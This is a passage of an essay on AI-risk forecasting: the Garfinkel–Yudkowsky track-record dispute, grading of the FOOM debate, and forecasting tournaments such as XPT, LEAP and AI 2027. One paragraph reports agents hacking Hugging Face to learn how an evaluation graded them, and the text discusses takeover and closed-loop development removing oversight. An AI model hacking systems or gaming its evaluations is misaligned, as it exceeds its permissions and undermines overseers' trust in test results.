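Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right, so people can support them without estimating the chance of catastrophe. They call the aim *resilience*, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Their examples include protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reports of AI incidents and early warning systems. They also want governments to fund research and gather evidence that could reduce the uncertainty.

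But they also favour some policies that could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if dangerous superintelligence is fairly unlikely in the near future, or if governments would see it coming in time to reverse the policy, so it still relies on a rough, unstated probability.

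The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a policy needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It finds some value in testing models before release if this gives defenders time to prepare. It rejects permanent limits on who can have powerful AI, because others can match the leading models within months and a defence that relies on a single barrier fails when that barrier does.

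*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In a note that September, Narayanan suggested that regulators focus on fully closed-loop AI development, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. He reasoned that people can stay in control if they have enough points at which to oversee the process, and that a closed loop could remove those points. His argument for regulating this dangerous practice doesn't rely on a probability of catastrophe, and readers can judge it by asking whether a closed loop would really remove oversight.

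Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further ones, provided the milestones are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it mattered little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. They would have people judge the risk of catastrophe from public reasons and from observations of how AI systems behave.

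Someone choosing a career or deciding where to donate doesn't have to justify the choice to every reasonable citizen, so the argument about state power doesn't apply to them, though the doubts about the numbers still do. Such a person can look for options that make sense at both 2% and 12%, but if their best option changes between those probabilities, they will have to decide which arguments about AI they find more convincing.

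## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI and could at best "die with dignity". The essay alarmed many readers even though it gave few arguments. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, suspected that people were taking Yudkowsky's word for it. In June he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which listed some of Yudkowsky's past claims that had turned out badly or looked overconfident. In the long argument that followed, people judged the same old texts very differently, often because they disagreed about AI itself.

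### What Garfinkel claimed

Garfinkel argued that people estimating AI risk shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about it. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone and had developed many of the main arguments, which would normally be reasons to give his views extra weight. But he thought Yudkowsky's mixed record and tendency towards overconfidence at least offset those reasons.

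The weight a reader gives Yudkowsky's estimate can greatly change the average. For example, a reader might average the estimates of ten people, nine of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 5% while the tenth, Yudkowsky, puts it at 99%. With equal weights, the average is about 14%. If Yudkowsky counts five times as much as each of the others, it's about 39%.

Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, which he called extremely high, and he urged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments. He noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him. But he worried that exaggerated estimates would lead people to neglect other dangers, make newcomers anxious and damage the reputation of everyone working on the problem.

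### Two predictions that failed

Two of Garfinkel's six examples had clear outcomes. In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010. He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it, and that it could destroy the planet. He therefore wanted superintelligent AI to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

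The second example is that in 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed his small team at the institute could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Nobody disputes that both predictions failed, but people disagreed about how confident Yudkowsky had been. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky went on to call the forecast for 2005 to 2020 "only a guess" that depended on funding, in a sentence Garfinkel hadn't quoted. The commenter thought Yudkowsky gave the range about a 70% chance of being right, not 90%. A well-calibrated person would miss 30% of the time at 70% confidence and 10% of the time at 90%. If an overconfident person would miss 60% of the time in either case, then at 70% this failure doubles the odds that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and at 90% it multiplies them by six.

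Garfinkel also cites the institute's technical work from those years. The institute advertised Flare, a new programming language, as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2005, Yudkowsky expected that a successor to his published theory of intelligence would let a handful of brilliant people build a general AI. Garfinkel knows of nothing important that anyone has built on this work. Gwern, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, agreed that Flare was ludicrous but said that almost no effort went into it. Gwern also defended the theory, saying that Yudkowsky had never ruled out other routes to AI and had mainly warned that they would be hard to make safe.

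### How much an old mistake should count

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the nanotechnology essay, though one reader thought he had written the relevant passage at 17. Another reader compared Garfinkel's use of it to digging up someone's school essays. As a teenager, this reader had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. The reader thought every leading figure in effective altruism must once have held opinions at least as silly. On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

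Garfinkel replied that most teenagers pick up their silly opinions from other people and do little about them, whereas Yudkowsky had reached an unusual view after a lot of thought, helped found an organisation because of it and spent years on it. The view also closely resembles his current one, since both predict that a new technology will probably kill everyone soon. Garfinkel added that he knows many people in their early twenties and expects their style of thinking to last.

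Yudkowsky had already discussed his early forecasts in a partly fictional dialogue. He conceded that someone might find them relevant, but he disliked the argument that because he was wrong when young, nobody else can do better. He pointed out that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts. He also thought being plainly wrong had helped him, because he might not have noticed the mistake in a vaguer forecast.

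Disowning a failed prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record, but understanding why it failed makes them less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel's sixth example was that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken his mixed record into account. He had found essays in which Yudkowsky explained why he took so long to worry about AI, but none that drew lessons from the nanotechnology scare for forecasting the next danger. The dialogue partly does this, though as an aside in a piece about other people's forecasts.

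Garfinkel used old examples because only old predictions about distant technologies have had time to fail clearly. This makes thinkers on AI hard to grade, because the forecasts that outsiders can grade most easily are ones these thinkers made when they were much younger, and most of the forecasts that reflect how they reason today can't be graded yet.

### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Garfinkel's third example is a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. People call it the FOOM debate, after a nickname for an AI that suddenly becomes vastly more capable by improving itself. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement with a few deep insights and little computing power. They would write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and it could soon take over the world.

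Hanson expected slower change spread across the whole economy, driven by computing power and accumulated knowledge. He also expected people to copy human brains into computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008.

To show how extreme Yudkowsky's view was, Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky considered it at least plausible for economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in little more than a week. According to a footnote, Hanson had brought up the number, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude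 before nanotechnology and more afterwards. Garfinkel thinks his point holds even if the figure is ten orders of magnitude over a longer time. That seems right, but a reader who skipped the footnote would be misled about what Yudkowsky predicted.

Garfinkel found four main reasons in the debate for expecting such a leap, and thought them far too weak:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
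- The brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system.
- A small change in design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who contribute nothing to science.
- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

He replies to the first that a program of ten million lines might be enough to match a human mind but could still take enormous computing power to train and run. Modern AI fits this description well, since the programs are short and companies spend huge sums on the computers that train them.

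### Four ways to mark the same debate

Most of these grades date from 2022 and 2023:

| Question | Garfinkel | Paul Christiano | Yudkowsky and other commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does progress depend on huge amounts of computing power? | Hanson was closer | Clear advantage to Hanson | AI improved quickly with more computing power, which Yudkowsky counts in his own favour |
| Does it depend on data and human knowledge? | Hanson was closer | Hanson, though it's early to judge | Split |
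| Can one simple design do many things? | Hanson put too much faith in separate modules | Clear advantage to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, and designs were even simpler than he expected |
| Will a small team make a sudden leap? | Probably not | Unsettled, but leaning towards Hanson | Some still expected sudden leaps |

On computing power, both sides cite the fact that researchers have made AI far more capable by training fairly simple programs on far more powerful computers. Garfinkel and Christiano emphasize the more powerful computers, while Yudkowsky emphasizes the simplicity of the programs. He later wrote that he had been right about the direction but hadn't gone far enough. Gwern thought Yudkowsky's expectations could be summed up well as simple, general programs taking over one field after another.

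In 2008 Yudkowsky expected an AI that was simple and needed little computing power to run, and so far he has been right only about the simplicity. Whether that makes him mostly right depends on which of the two matters more for the danger, which people were already disputing in the original debate. He got the important part right if simple designs are what make a sudden leap possible, but wrong if the need for expensive computers keeps any one group from racing ahead.

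Yudkowsky conceded one surprise, that AI systems had become much more capable without improving themselves. This made it more plausible to him that they would stay near human level for a while before any intelligence explosion.

The split over the role of human knowledge was even odder. Hanson had praised Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense facts into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate claim by claim, gives this point to Yudkowsky because modern AI doesn't need Cyc. Garfinkel also calls Cyc a dead end. Christiano still favoured Hanson on the wider question, since the most useful systems of the time learned mainly by imitating human experts. One commenter gave Hanson the point on Cyc because they thought language models were an impressive toy and Cyc had been the right approach all along. That view of language models now looks wrong, though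 the commenter's score did follow from it.

Hanson expected AI systems to be able to share what they've learned with one another, and graders also disagreed about whether he was right. One reader said he was, because researchers can merge two related networks by averaging their weights. Christiano sided with Yudkowsky because companies mostly train each new model from scratch.

### The one question that events helped to settle

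In 2022, a commenter told Christiano that OpenAI had about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. The commenter thought nine smart people could build a leading system within a year or two for around $10 million. Christiano agreed that very few people had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, but said neither was anywhere near able to take over the world. He expected budgets and teams to keep growing, and he expected AI tools to take closer to a year than a week to become twice as useful.

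Ten months later, someone counted about 290 names on GPT-4's list of contributors. The commenter, who had already become less confident in the small-team view, accepted this as evidence against it.

Readers could check Christiano's prediction without first agreeing about AI risk, because he had written down what he expected and other people could count the names. However, the count only shows how many people it took to build one model in 2023. It doesn't settle whether a later AI could suddenly improve itself, which is the part of the debate that matters most for catastrophe.

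Christiano thought neither man's statements in 2008 were precise enough to grade properly, and he wished both had made clear predictions. He found Yudkowsky's statements too vague to turn into an accurate picture of the future. Yudkowsky's incorrect bet that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson is a better example for a critic, but Garfinkel's list doesn't include it.

### Marking arguments as if they were predictions

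Two more of Garfinkel's examples aren't really forecasts. In one, he says that Yudkowsky treated the case for AI risk as nearly decisive when it still had large gaps. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time relied on a very fast takeoff from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and that many researchers have since become less convinced that takeoff would be so fast.

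A critic replied that the arguments hold whether the takeoff lasts a week or several years. The critic put the chance of doom above 50% and concluded that Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident.

The other example concerns "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising a single measure of value. Yudkowsky used such an argument prominently in a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Rohin Shah had objected that the theorem implies little about how AI systems will behave, and Garfinkel agrees. The critic thought that people had misunderstood Yudkowsky, and that the argument depends mainly on competition and economic efficiency.

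No event can settle either example soon, so a reader has to decide whether the arguments were good. Garfinkel is open about this and tells readers to disregard the first example if they find his criticisms unfair. But a reader who finds the arguments for doom weak will already have a low estimate of the risk. If they then mark the same arguments as failures on Yudkowsky's record, and lower their estimate again because his record is poor, they count one opinion twice. An admirer who counts the arguments as successes makes the same mistake in the other direction.

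The critic also noticed that the examples don't fit well together, because Yudkowsky still believes most of what Garfinkel criticises in the later ones. Garfinkel can argue that Yudkowsky is wrong, but can't reasonably expect him to admit errors he doesn't think he made.

### Choosing examples because they're bad

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He normally disapproves of picking examples this way, but he thought it was fair here because Yudkowsky's readers already admire him and Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes.

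A list of failures is very weak evidence of how often someone fails. Suppose two people have each made 100 public predictions, and one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 40%. A critic who looks for six failures has about a 94% chance of finding them in the better forecaster's record, and is almost certain to find them in the other's. Finding them therefore raises the odds that someone is the worse forecaster by only about 6%. If the critic had drawn six predictions at random and all six had failed, the odds would have risen by a factor of about 4,000.

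Garfinkel's examples would be much stronger evidence if they were the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, since a person has only a few of those. Garfinkel originally meant to claim that they were, but while writing he realised that he couldn't defend this without a much more thorough review, so he dropped the claim and kept the examples. They can still correct the views of a reader who has only heard about Yudkowsky's successes, but they don't show whether his record is worse than that of other people who have thought about AI for decades. Garfinkel's thesis depends on that comparison.

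### Credit for raising the problem early

Gwern thought Garfinkel had ignored Yudkowsky's most important success. In the 1990s, even people on futurist mailing lists often assumed that any intelligent machine would automatically be kind. Yudkowsky spent years arguing otherwise, and Gwern credited him with creating the field of AI safety. Garfinkel had cited a survey in which researchers gave less weight to the scenario Yudkowsky favoured than they had when they entered the field. Gwern replied that without Yudkowsky, most of those researchers wouldn't be in the field.

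Others disputed how much credit Yudkowsky deserves. One commenter found a 1998 exchange in which he argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motivation to act morally, an idea that later became central to the case for AI risk.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky deserved credit for how many people had moved towards his views, but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. He imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, but to nowhere near 50%. If they went from 1% to 5%, and 5% was right, then compared with forecasting 5%, the 50% forecast adds about 0.2 to the expected Brier score, while the 1% forecast adds less than 0.002. The person who gave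 the warning was right that others should raise their estimates, but their own estimate was much less accurate.

He later added that pioneers may be attached to their theories, and that some of them are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. He also argued that a person's influence is a poor guide to their accuracy, since Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as reliable if he had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had given people the same ideas.

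### A mixed record as the "price of entry"

Ngo, who favors deferring to whole worldviews, objected most strongly to Garfinkel's main claim. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic and said that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He thought that if nobody could write a similar post about another researcher, it was almost always because that researcher had never made any big claims.

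Garfinkel replied that Ngo had shown Yudkowsky to be unusually innovative, which Garfinkel had never denied. By 2022 people in effective altruism mostly agreed that AI risk was serious. They still needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%, and a talent for new ideas doesn't make someone better at judging that.

Ngo also thought the comparison was unfair to people who say what they think. If Yudkowsky gives his independent impressions while more cautious researchers give all-things-considered views, he will look less well calibrated even if his reasoning is just as good. This is a good point, but it also gives readers a reason not to adopt his numbers as they stand.

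Ngo defended Yudkowsky's record by citing Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agrees that AI will eventually be far more capable than humans, that little time may pass between weak and very strong systems, and that people would have very little chance of staying in control once incredibly powerful unaligned AI was running on a server farm. Ngo called the number of agreements a significant testament to Yudkowsky's record. But these claims were about the future when Christiano listed them, so his agreement shows that a respected colleague found many of Yudkowsky's arguments convincing, not that events had proved Yudkowsky right. Ngo's defense relies on judging arguments as much as Garfinkel's criticism of the record does.

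### What Garfinkel withdrew and what he kept

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that readers could fairly see his main claim as under-supported. He had listed evidence against Yudkowsky's reliability but had done little to weigh it against Yudkowsky's experience and role in developing the arguments. He said he should have either defended the claim properly or offered the examples only as some evidence. He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen them.

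He thought he might remove the example about coherence arguments, because commenters had shown him a more favourable way to read Yudkowsky. He also wanted to narrow his claim about fast takeoff. He would say only that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident in it, not that researchers now agree it won't happen.

He stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He still gave a lot of weight to the nanotechnology example, and he thought the records of influential thinkers should be open to public discussion. This left a warning about overconfidence, supported mainly by the two oldest examples, and a much weaker claim about how Yudkowsky compares with other researchers.

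### The complaint about a double standard

A few weeks earlier, Jotto999 had criticised Yudkowsky for claiming a good track record without registered, numerical forecasts. Yudkowsky had named himself among the few people who had made correct bold predictions about AI, along with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who foresaw how much language models would improve with size. When Garfinkel's post appeared, Jotto999 shared it on Twitter.

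Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, called this a double standard. Garfinkel's examples weren't registered or numerical either, so anyone who excludes informal successes should exclude informal failures too. Bensinger also objected to the narrow definition of a track record. Linus Pauling made great discoveries in chemistry and later argued badly for huge doses of vitamin C. Both are evidence about his judgement, though he attached no probabilities to either.

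Jotto999 answered that under Bensinger's rule nobody could criticise a pundit who avoids forecasts that others can score. Yudkowsky tells people he anticipates events well, so it's fair to point to things he seems to have got wrong. Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's post didn't provide a real forecasting record, but said that informal evidence is still worth something, though less than scored forecasts.

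This defence works for a limited claim. A few bad misses are enough to cast doubt on someone's claim to an excellent record, even if no one can calculate a score. To show that the record is poor overall, a critic would also need to count the successes in the same way. Garfinkel called the record "at best fairly mixed", which is about the strongest conclusion this kind of evidence can support.

Scored forecasts might not have ended the argument either. Christiano had offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost anything in the near future. Yudkowsky replied that they would probably both extrapolate the same trends, since he expected life to go on much as usual until the world suddenly began to end. If two people give the same probabilities on every ordinary question, the results can't show which of them is right about the end. Christiano doubted that their forecasts would match. He thought Yudkowsky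 would expect too many sudden breaks in trends and overestimate DeepMind's lead over its rivals, both of which can be tested.

Bensinger guessed that a hundred old forecasts about narrow AI tests would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well people reason about general AI. He added that he would change his mind if somebody turned out to be remarkably good at predicting machine learning.

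### Auditing the reasons as well as the results

Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, tried a more systematic method on Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu checked both how Zitron's predictions turned out and whether his reasons made sense. Someone on Reddit had already posted a list of Zitron's failures, but Luu suspected its author might have picked the worst ones. He therefore asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favor right or wrong predictions, read the originals, and removed any that were untestable or bound to come true.

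Luu found that nearly all of the Zitron claims he could check were wrong. In November 2024 Zitron said that Meta was a dying company and that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Between 2023 and 2025, revenue rose by 49% at Meta, 34% at Microsoft and 31% at Google's parent company. Zitron also said that Google's boss should lose his job for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users, but Gemini reached 750 million.

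Luu thought Zitron's reasons were no better. Zitron's evidence about Meta included a fall in Facebook's users, but that figure seems to have come from an unreliable outside estimate, and the company's own figures showed growing use of its products. Zitron also contradicted himself by saying that Google was desperately pushing AI into everything while doubting that its AI had reached 500 million users, which such a push could easily have achieved.

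Luu's method avoids one of the main weaknesses of Garfinkel's list, because Luu didn't choose the predictions for being wrong. He also found a mistake in the Reddit list. Its author had marked Zitron down for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but Zitron had said that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu left this prediction out because a company that can't cover its costs nearly always has to do one or the other.

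Some weak points remain. ChatGPT may have favoured famous predictions, and nobody can say how Zitron would have done on the claims Luu removed as untestable. Luu also treats Zitron's furious tone as a sign of near-certainty, though Ngo had warned against inferring probabilities from tone. An angry writer may call a forecast absurd without being 99% sure it's wrong.

Luu had done a similar study of famous futurists in 2022, reading whole books to collect their predictions. The group included Buckminster Fuller, who thought people might one day travel by radio. Luu found that the futurists were generally wrong and had reasoned badly, and he rated Zitron's reasoning as about average for the group. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and put the figure at 7%. A gap this large shows that two people can grade even written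 predictions very differently if they haven't agreed on the rules beforehand.

Luu also looks at how people behave after their predictions fail. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in the late 1960s and 1970s that overpopulation would soon cause mass starvation. In 2015 he said that if he were writing then, his language would be even more apocalyptic. Unlike Ehrlich, Yudkowsky disowned his early forecasts, although Garfinkel would point out that Yudkowsky's current warning closely resembles them.

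Luu notes that someone can be wrong for good reasons or right for bad ones, and that it's hard to know how far to trust either kind of person. He didn't have to decide in Zitron's case because he thought both the predictions and the reasons were bad. Yudkowsky's case is harder because his early dates were wrong but he was right to expect simple, general AI, and able people still disagree about the arguments behind his warnings. Luu could check Zitron's reasoning about Meta against the company's accounts. Checking Yudkowsky's reasoning about superhuman AI would mean working through the arguments, and two people who did so might disagree as much as Garfinkel and Gwern did.

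## Who has forecast AI progress accurately, and how much that should count

Garfinkel and his critics had to grade old essays that contained few dates or probabilities. The XPT's forecasts could be scored because its participants gave numerical answers to 172 questions in 2022. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of those questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September.

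### The XPT's first 38 answers

The resolved questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

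However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Someone who extended past trends in 2022 would have done at least as well as someone who deferred to either group.

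On AI, the two groups did differ. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

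On average, the superforecasters gave the four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. If we treat the outcomes as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

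Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have done better there because they understood the technology, or because people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect fast progress and AI happened to be the field that moved fast.

An earlier experiment somewhat supports the first explanation. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, forecasts from both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low, and the result on MATH was higher than almost anything they had thought plausible. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A fixed habit of optimism wouldn't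 explain why the researchers learned faster.

### LEAP and the shrinking gap

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that will run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding paper, says the aim is to find out what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI and why. The panel began with 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The XPT had only about 30 AI experts, so LEAP should be a better test of what AI experts know.

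In the first three surveys, superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI progress were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would make 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

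For one early result, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after titotal and other readers objected. The two are different because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will.

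Between 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' estimates of AI's impact rose about twice as much as experts' did, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. LEAP had asked both groups how large the impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

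The superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of a measure called the time horizon, developed by the testing organisation METR. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The median superforecaster expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

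The superforecasters and the experts gave almost the same forecasts for the end of 2026, 3.5 and 3.4 hours respectively, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which nearly matched both forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. In 2025 it doubled roughly every three and a half months, at least for tasks that AI completes half the time, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to nearly eight hours by the end of the year. A simple trend line again looks more accurate than either group's forecast, and this time a reader would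 have gained nothing by trusting the experts over the superforecasters.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

The widest comparison so far is by Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panel member and co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who took what the leaders predicted would happen in six months, and expected it to take six to 18 months, would have done pretty well.

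| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
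| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own two forecasts in the table were higher than most of the panel's, so most panellists missed by even more. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. AI reached 94% about a year later, so progress on this test was roughly five times as fast as he had expected.

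He puts this down to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Thinking in percentage points can therefore lead a forecaster to expect a score of 12% after 10%, when they should expect 20%. Even when extrapolating a trend, a forecaster has to decide which trend to use and on what scale.

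By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. He predicted that the 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, and in October that forecast looked on track.

### How well *AI 2027* did

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast of very fast progress, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate. He estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the forecast's co-authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), had earlier put the pace at about 65% in February, then raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in.

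The results varied a lot between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, at around $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that overall progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

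One of the grades depends on whether we compare AI progress with the forecasters' published graph of future time horizons, which contained an error, or with the model behind it. AI has moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model. The first figure seems the fairer grade for the forecast, since the graph is what readers saw. The second is better evidence of whether the model was any good.

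*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Delays can last much longer than speed-ups, so they would have expected reality to lag somewhat behind the scenario. If the true pace is 75% of the scenario's, the scenario was too fast by about a third. That error is much smaller than Todd's on FrontierMath, but the 75% is an average over many measures, which will nearly always look better than the worst single miss.

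### The mathematics forecasts

Almost every group badly misjudged AI progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

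In August and September 2025, LEAP asked an easier version of the question that also counted cases where AI "substantially" assisted. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the answers of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The experts put the chance at 60% by 2040 and, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, 20% by 2030. Their answers for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter at 81% or higher and a quarter at 30% or lower. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027.

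In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' median forecast had put the event 30 years away, but it took less than two. LEAP's experts did better, but they had given the event only a 20% chance, and it happened four years before the forecast's deadline.

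Todd had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success should raise our opinion of him a little, but a single correct prediction picked out afterwards is weak evidence of skill.

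The AI researchers who said 2054 were specialists, so the mathematics results are better treated as evidence that specialists can also be very wrong about their own subject than as another case of experts outperforming superforecasters.

### Who chose the measures

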